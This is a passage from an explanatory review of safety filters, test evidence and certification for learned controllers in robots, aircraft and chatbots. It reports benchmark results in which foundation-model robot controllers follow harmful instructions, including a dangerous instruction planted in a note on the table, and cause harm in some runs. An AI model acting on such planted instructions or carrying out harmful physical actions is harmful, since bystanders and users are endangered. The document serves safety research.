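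| Learned barrier filter of Oh and colleagues | Test score | 50 simulated trials against one learned opponent |
| Learned filter of So and colleagues | Test score | The disturbances used in the tests |

A network that has been tested but not proven safe can still be part of a system with a safety proof if the filter simulates it before relying on it, as PS2-RL does with its learned fallback. Oh and colleagues suggest a similar check for their own networks, using a fast simulator to run the fallback against the opponent while the robot is operating. With this check, errors in the network make the filter intervene too often, but the robot can still fall if the simulator is wrong.

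## What if the unsafe states cannot be written down or measured?

The inequality p < 0 defines the car's failure set, and sensors measure both of the car's state variables. Many harms have no such description. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but nobody can write a spill as an inequality in the robot's joint angles. Tearing a bag or frightening a bystander is just as hard to define. Even if there were a formula for spills, using it would require the position of every sweet, and a camera records only pixel colours.

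A camera can also fail to capture the quantity that determines safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter trained on colour and infrared images succeeded in all 20 trials, while one trained on colour images alone failed in 85 per cent of them.

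### Keeping track of what the state might be

When a controller can't observe the state, it can use its readings to work out which states are possible. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Robust methods keep every state that fits the readings so far, as some shields do. Probabilistic methods keep a belief, which gives each possible state a probability.

Suppose the car is travelling at exactly 20 m/s and its distance sensor can be wrong by up to two metres. A reading of 60 metres means the wall is between 58 and 62 metres away. A tenth of a second later the car has moved two metres, so the wall is between 56 and 60 metres away. If the sensor now reads 59, the distance must also be between 57 and 61, which narrows it to between 57 and 60. A robust controller then acts as if the wall were 57 metres away.

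As an example of a belief, suppose a robot is about to tip an opaque bottle that is equally likely to be empty or full of rice. Its fingertip sensor reads "heavy" for 90 per cent of full bottles and 10 per cent of empty ones. A "heavy" reading raises the probability that the bottle is full from 50 to 90 per cent.

Both methods require a designer who knows which quantities are hidden. Kim and colleagues call these quantities "known unknowns". Somebody had to decide that the bottle's contents mattered before the program could assign them a probability. If a program learns its own description of the state from images, that description may leave out the temperature of the wax, and then the program cannot account for uncertainty about it.

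### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

People who can't write a constraint down may still obey it, so a program can try to infer it from their behaviour. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) summarises a family of such methods called inverse constraint learning. These methods assume that an expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows, so any path that would have earned more must break the constraint.

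Suppose a waiter always walks 12 metres round a rug instead of 8 metres across it. A program that assumes the waiter wants to save time will infer that the direct path is forbidden. It can't determine which part of that path is forbidden, or whether the waiter prefers to walk past the window. Some versions of this method don't need to know the reward, but they still need demonstrations that are at least locally optimal for some task.

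Demonstrations also don't distinguish failures from states that make failure unavoidable. A careful driver is never 30 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s, so the program would learn to avoid that state as well as the collision. This does no harm if the program controls a car with the same brakes. In a car with weaker brakes, more states are unsafe, and the inferred constraint would miss some of them.

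### Reachability in a latent space

Nakamura and colleagues ask less of people, who only have to label the images in which a failure has already happened. Their method then works out from which earlier states the failure was unavoidable. It has four steps:

- Train a world model. This is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and predicts the next z from the present one and the robot's action.
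- Train a classifier ℓ(z) on the labelled images, so that it is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
- Train a safety value function V(z) with the discounted equation from the previous section, using ℓ(z) as the margin and the world model in place of the real dynamics.
- While the robot runs, use V and the learned fallback in a switching filter, with the world model predicting the result of each proposed action.

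The third step happens entirely inside the world model, so the robot spills nothing more once the researchers have collected their data. But the data must include some spills, because the model cannot predict outcomes unlike those it was trained on.

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, and a grid calculation gave the exact safe set. Using images and the car's heading, the latent filter classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a network that received the true state. Of 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the latent filter's fallback succeeded from 240 and the other network's from 246.

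In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. The table compares the latent filter with a filter that is based on a constrained Markov decision process and rejects actions when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds a limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

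| Filter | Lifted the green block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random movements, 150 in which an operator lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 with spills. The researchers then deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A good controller lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

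The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. V also has to be recomputed for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training V for many possible constraints. At run time, the user supplies an example image of a failure, and latent states similar enough to it count as failures.

### When the world model is wrong

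Even an exact solution for V would guarantee only that the robot avoids failure in the world model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong.

Some errors merely make the filter too cautious. When the simulated car's training data contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Other errors can lead the filter to allow dangerous actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on data in which the car never entered a forbidden area. When the model was used to simulate the car entering that area, it predicted that the car would jump out to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

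Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations. But the networks can all make similar wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, the adaptive filter from the previous section, also failed, because it compares the network's safety values with one another, and values learned from the same wrong model can be consistent even when they are wrong.

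Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image. The filter then rates an action by the least safe state within the recent prediction error. For example, if predictions of the car's distance had been wrong by up to three metres, the filter would check every distance within three metres of the predicted one.

They tested this on a robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, using 480 replays of recorded movements. When the camera images reached the filter ten steps late, it prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. In simulation, UNISafe had fewer failures when the model was wrong, but the robot often stalled.

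This method's guarantee is much weaker than a proof of safety. With the tomato experiment's settings, it gives at least a 75 per cent chance that the model's error exceeds the filter's allowance on no more than about 45 per cent of steps in a long run. The guarantee also requires exchangeable runs, as ordinary conformal prediction does.

Measuring what the latent state contains can reveal some problems before the robot moves. Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes. For the wax, colour images removed about 22 per cent and infrared images 80 per cent. Accuracy alone did not reveal this gap, since a classifier that used colour images was right 87 per cent of the time, but only because most images showed safe wax. Using infrared images in training made a filter that had only colour images at run time safer but more cautious.

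A latent state that works well for planning may work poorly for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that miss hazards equally often. A filter with a separate latent state, trained only on safety labels, blocked about half as many safe actions as one that used the planner's latent state.

### Foundation models in control of robots

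A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water. To recognise this hazard, a controller needs knowledge of phones and water. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, have this knowledge and can now control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, RoboRisk, to measure how often these models cause harm when controlling robot arms.

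RoboRisk has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, like the one about the phone. Others require a safe route, such as carrying a cup of milk around a power strip. Some tasks change while the robot is moving, as when a hand enters the basket where the robot is about to put a knife. In others, a note on the table contains a dangerous instruction, or the user mentions an allergy that the robot must remember later. Near misses count as harm. People judged every run because the researchers could not define every possible hazard in advance.

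The same paper proposes a safeguard, also called LEASH, which adds 13 written safety rules and three checks. A separate, faster model uses the camera images to score the safety of the task, then of each action, and then of each pouring movement or gripper opening just before it happens. The last check is meant to catch changes in the scene, such as a cat jumping into the basket after the robot picked up the dumbbell. If the task scores too low, LEASH ends it. If either later score is too low, LEASH blocks the action, and the foundation model has to choose another or stop.

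| Model | Harm in simulation | With LEASH | Harm on the physical robot | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 runs | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

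Each simulation figure covers 276 runs. The physical tests are much smaller, and no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. LEASH increased running time in simulation by less than 2 per cent for the two models measured, and every model completed more tasks safely with it. However, the four models that caused no harm on the physical robot never completed the two tasks that involved a blade near a person's hand, with or without LEASH.

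The models had no written rules in the runs without LEASH, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the checks. The rules probably matter a great deal, because in simulation the first check blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. Some rules also match the benchmark closely. One forbids carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, which is what several tasks test. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well LEASH handles hazards that nobody thought to put in the rules.

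LEASH also differs from the safety filters described earlier because it does not check whether a safe continuation exists. When it blocks an action, the arm stays where it is until the model finds a better one. Staying still is harmless if the arm is holding a phone, but may be dangerous if it is holding a hot pan over somebody's hand.

### Accidents without a faulty part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents arise from interactions between parts that each meet their specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the jolt of its legs unfolding caused the sensors in them to briefly signal a landing, and the software then shut down the engines some 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved normally and the software met its requirements, but those requirements did not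 mention the false signal.

The same can happen to the car. Suppose its safety filter assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², but a second program protects the battery by limiting braking to 4 m/s² when the battery is full. Each program works as designed, but together they cause the same crash as the worn brake pads did earlier.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem for the whole system, including its operators and managers. In her method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts consider each command in the system and ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Their answers can add missing states to the failure set, but only states the analysts think of.

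### A conversation as a dynamical system

A chatbot can also contribute to an accident without making an obvious mistake. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) imagine a child who asks a chatbot how to heat some food. The chatbot suggests putting it in a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The advice was harmless when the chatbot gave it, just as the car at constant speed breaks no rule until it is too close to stop.

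One proposal treats a conversation between a person and an AI model as a dynamical system. The state is the model's internal representation of the conversation, the input is the model's next message, and the disturbance is whatever the person might do in response. The failure set contains the states in which the person has suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin. A safety filter would check each message against the person's worst plausible response and change the message if needed. For example, it would change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

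Designers could write general rules for the failure set, and the model could use common sense to supply obvious dangers. Users could state personal needs, such as an allergy, or the model could infer them from users' behavior.

Text, however, has no agreed dynamics, because no physical law predicts how a person will respond to a sentence, and no agreed failure set, because people disagree about which conversations are harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that the AI model lacks information about how a person's beliefs change and may fail to detect that a remark has hurt somebody. They also expect learned models to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

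On dynamics, they answer that a filter needs only a set of plausible responses, without the probability of each, and that language models can help generate this set. But if the set includes every possible response, almost any message could lead to harm, and the chatbot can say nothing useful. If the set is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover some real users.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should define the failure set by outcomes in the world, such as a collision or an overdrawn account, rather than by the words that led to them. They trained a small language model to estimate a safety value function from text and to act as the fallback, then tested it on three simulated tasks.

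In the first, a model steered a car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. The trained model reached the goal in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A controller that received the true state reached the goal in 85 per cent and failed in 13 per cent. GPT-5, the best of the general-purpose models tested, reached the goal in 40 per cent of runs with minimal reasoning. The trained model overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56 per cent of the actions after which its fallback would fail.

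The driving task also showed why a filter needs a fallback. Most safeguards for language models block unsafe outputs, but a car whose steering command is blocked keeps moving towards the obstacle. A blocking safeguard reduced crashes only because the simulation stopped whenever the safeguard intervened, and the car reached its goal no more often than before.

The second task was to keep an online shopping basket under $50 by removing at most five items. The trained model succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o. The same small model without this training succeeded from five.

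In the third task, which came closest to a conversation, the filter gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. This reduced failures from 55 to 25 per cent, or from 68 to 57 per cent when the driver listened only to urgent advice. But a separate program supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the filter only had to persuade the driver to make it.

All three tasks had a simulator and a failure that a program could measure, and none involved a human user. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many uses of AI lack a reliable simulator and that their filter works for only one fixed definition of failure. Their reply is convincing for collisions and budgets, but it does not yet answer the objection for a conversation that might leave somebody humiliated or misinformed, where neither the harm nor the steps leading to it are easy to simulate.

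## What evidence justifies using a learned controller where failure is dangerous?

The latent filters, robot arms and text-based safeguards in the previous section are supported by test results but not by proofs of safety. Tests may be enough for a robot that might spill sweets. But where a failure could kill someone, the acceptable failure rate is so low that tests alone can seldom confirm it, so engineers also need proofs and checks that run while the machine is in use.

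### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a controller fails on a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were above 3/n, this chance would be less than 5 per cent, so engineers who see no failures in n runs conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3/n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, p could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million runs. A single failure among the 10,000 raises the limit to about 0.047 per cent.

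Hobbs and colleagues explain that designers in commercial aviation must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Confirming such a rate by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly day and night for about 340 years without a failure. Retraining would restart the count, because the earlier flights tested a different controller.

The limit of 3/n also holds only if the tests resemble use. Suppose the car completes 10,000 approaches to the wall on dry roads without a crash. In use, 2 per cent of approaches are on wet roads, and the car crashes on one in ten of those. Its true crash rate is 0.2 per cent, nearly seven times the 0.03 per cent limit the tests seemed to establish. A representative sample would have included about 200 wet approaches and would almost certainly have exposed the fault. But if only one approach in 100,000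 is on ice, a representative sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any. Testers have to seek out such conditions and count them separately. If the car completes 300 approaches on ice without a crash, the upper limit on its crash rate on ice is 1 per cent.

The runs must also be independent. If a simulator's brakes are stronger than the real ones, all 10,000 simulated runs share the error, and another 10,000 would not reveal it. Choosing a controller by its test record also makes that record less reliable. If a team tests 20 versions for n runs each, and each version has a true failure rate of 3/n, each has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one has a clean record is about 64 per cent, so the team needs fresh tests for the version it picks.

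Records of other people's decisions do not test the controller either. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a program that learned to direct aircraft in a simulator. The simulator predicts flight paths using data from more than 20 million flights recorded by NATS, the British air traffic service. The data make the simulator more realistic, but they do not count as 20 million incident-free runs by the program, because it directed none of those flights. It would have given different instructions, which would have produced different traffic.

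### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Auto GCAS, the program that pulled an unconscious student pilot out of a dive over Arizona, shows how engineers justify a safety filter in practice. Using the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map, it continually simulates a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5g. If the simulated path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the program carries out the manoeuvre. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

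The designers also had to decide how late the program should act. They measured this by the time available, meaning the time left before a recovery would have to start to avoid scraping the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

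An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s with its wings level loses 100 metres of height per second. It loses about another 140 metres while pulling 5g to level out, ignoring the short time it needs to build up to 5g. Over flat ground, the time available is 1.5 seconds at a height of about 290 metres and zero at 140 metres. Without buffers, the program should therefore act between those two heights.

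### Why "do no harm" comes first

Auto GCAS was required, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the order looks odd for a collision avoidance system, but report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance.

The program can itself cause a crash. If a navigation failure gave it the wrong direction for up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The program is therefore not allowed to start a recovery when a system it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt any recovery.

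The other reason is that pilots can switch the program off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose its protection. False recoveries can outnumber real ones because pilots rarely need saving. Suppose a pilot needs saving once in 100,000 flight hours. If the program also pulls up without cause once in 1,000 hours, 100 of every 101 recoveries are false. The designers gave pilots a second mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, to reduce the temptation to switch the program off.

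This order of priorities depends on having a pilot. Auto GCAS can safely do nothing when a sensor fails because a competent pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. If a filter that guards an unverified neural network stops acting, the network flies unprotected, so the designer has to provide another fallback for failures of the filter itself.

### The record since 2014

Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the US Air Force and NASA, and the company's page *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated these figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force Research Laboratory's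 *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count includes the F-22 pilot whose rescue in June 2020 is described in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

A count of saves is good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of times the system should have acted and did not. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged F-16 into the ground.

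The tests before deployment could not have established a very low failure rate either. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries. Even if every recovery succeeded, that would show only that the failure rate was below about 0.2 per cent per recovery. Even if the program never pulled up without cause in the 141 hours, it could still do so as often as once every 47 hours. The case for the system therefore also relied on evidence other than failure counts, such as the use of a single manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance and pilots already knew from training.

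### Learned controllers on real machines

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but in 2026 the US Air Force was also flying F-16s in which humans supervised an AI pilot. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026) describes a flight of the X-62A, an experimental F-16, during a simulated attack. An AI agent that the Air Force had trained turned the aircraft sharply, accelerated and descended until it broke the missile's lock, while two pilots sat in the cockpit with their hands off the stick, ready to take over. The flight tested whether the agent could evade a missile at all. By the reasoning above, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

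A second programme, VENOM, aims to collect a large amount of flight data. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), which summarises a report by the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The autonomy software runs on top of the aircraft's unchanged core electronics, while a human pilot commands the take-off and can override the software. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year under the software, a year without failure would limit the failure rate to one in 400 hours, which is useful for development but far from one in a billion.

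The Unitree G1 humanoid described earlier ran in the real world without a filter or a measured failure rate, which may be reasonable for a robot that can fall over without hurting anyone.

A human who can override the software is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the 30-degree dive, an alert pilot would normally pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare. A pilot supervising the software has to wait until that point, then notice that it has not pulled up and react, all within the remaining 1.5 seconds. Taking over earlier would interrupt many manoeuvres that the software would have completed safely.

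### What standards and regulators require

Conventional aviation software is built from written requirements that engineers can trace to lines of code, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives this as the reason established standards, such as DO-178 for aircraft software, are insufficient for AI-based systems.

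One solution is to certify the filter instead of the network. ASTM International's voluntary standard F3269 covers runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with the original form of Simplex, which lets operators use a main controller that nobody could certify under current rules. The standard also covers aircraft with several backup controllers, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

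European regulators are working out what evidence to expect about the network itself. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects the developer to declare the conditions in which the system will operate, show that it performs safely there, including in abnormal and extreme cases, and show that the training data represent those conditions. After deployment, the operator has to watch for declining performance and changes in the data. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the human's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

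These expectations were not yet binding rules in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, that proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, and a second proposal was to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of broader technical guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA, this draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not be present.

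For machines on the ground, the main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and, under a correction made in July 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess many kinds of machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an independent assessment. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in.

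The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include networks that learned their behaviour in the factory and no longer change. On the broader reading, a filter that relies on a learned safety value function needs an independent assessment. A learned controller behind a conventional filter might not need one on either reading, because the filter ensures the safety function.

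### Building a safety argument

A safety argument connects a claim about a machine to the evidence for it. For the car, the claim might be that it hits the wall on fewer than one trip in a million, as long as it stays within its operational design domain. The first part of the evidence is a proof that the car never hits the wall, whatever action the learned controller outputs, if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the distance reading is within two metres of the truth and the filter runs on time. The rest of the evidence must show that these conditions hold, or that the car detects in time when they do not.

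| Assumption of the proof | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Full braking on wet and dry roads | Compare the braking commanded with the braking achieved |
| Distance is accurate to 2 metres | Readings at known distances | Compare two different sensors |
| The filter runs every 0.1 seconds | Analysis of its longest running time | A separate timer brakes the car if the filter's signal stops |
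| The wall stands still | Choice of route | Compare successive readings with the car's own speed |

Auto GCAS includes checks of this kind. Hobbs and colleagues also mention "heartbeat" signals, which show that a component is still running, and tests that reject implausible readings.

Dividing the claim in this way greatly reduces the testing needed. To confirm directly that the car crashes on at most one trip in a million, engineers would need three million trips without a crash. If they instead measure the brakes on 30,000 representative trips and never find them below 4 m/s², weak brakes occur on at most one trip in 10,000. If the monitor also detects weak brakes in all of 300 trials, it misses at most one case in 100. Undetected brake failures then occur on at most one trip in a million. Each of the two limits has 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence.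 The other assumptions need separate evidence, and their risks add to this one.

Such an argument can also go wrong at the multiplication, which requires the 300 trials to resemble the brake failures that occur in use. If the trials used worn pads but most real failures come from ice, a monitor that measures speed at the wheels may fail together with the brakes, because a locked wheel reads zero while the car keeps sliding. Gentle braking is also a poor check, because a car that slows at 1 m/s² may not be able to slow at 4 m/s². And a correct warning 30 metres from the wall comes too late at 20 m/s, since the car needs 50 metres to stop even at 4 m/s².

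Hazards outside the proof are harder to notice. The argument for the car leaves out the lorry behind it, which may be unable to stop as quickly. Two proven filters can also conflict, for instance if one makes an aircraft climb to avoid the ground while the other makes it descend to avoid another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe choosing between several recoveries as an open research problem. One approach is Auto ICAS, which handles avoidance of the ground and other aircraft together. Before flight tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that the algorithms were ready for use but that aircraft still lacked a suitable data link to exchange positions and speeds.

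### When stopping is not safe

Every proof of this kind needs a final set of states where the machine can safely remain. For the car, that means standing still in front of the wall. Stopping is not always safe, however. A car standing on a level crossing is in danger, and so is a humanoid robot whose emergency stop cuts the power to its legs. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as its final safe set.

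Stopping near a satellite does not always keep a spacecraft in place. Suppose a satellite circles the Earth every 90 minutes and a spacecraft inspecting it stops 100 metres above it. The spacecraft is then on a slightly larger orbit that takes longer to complete, so one orbit later it has drifted almost four kilometres behind. Without using its engines, it can wait directly ahead of or behind the satellite on the same orbit, or circle the satellite on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. An ellipse that passes 100 metres above and below the satellite passes 200 metres ahead of and behind it, so the spacecraft never comes closer than 100 metres.

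Even a small disturbance takes the spacecraft off such a path, so the fallback needs a controller that steers it back, and each correction uses fuel. Circling also uses fuel, so a proof that the aeroplane can circle safely for ever holds only until the tank is empty. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the aeroplane can reach a runway and land.
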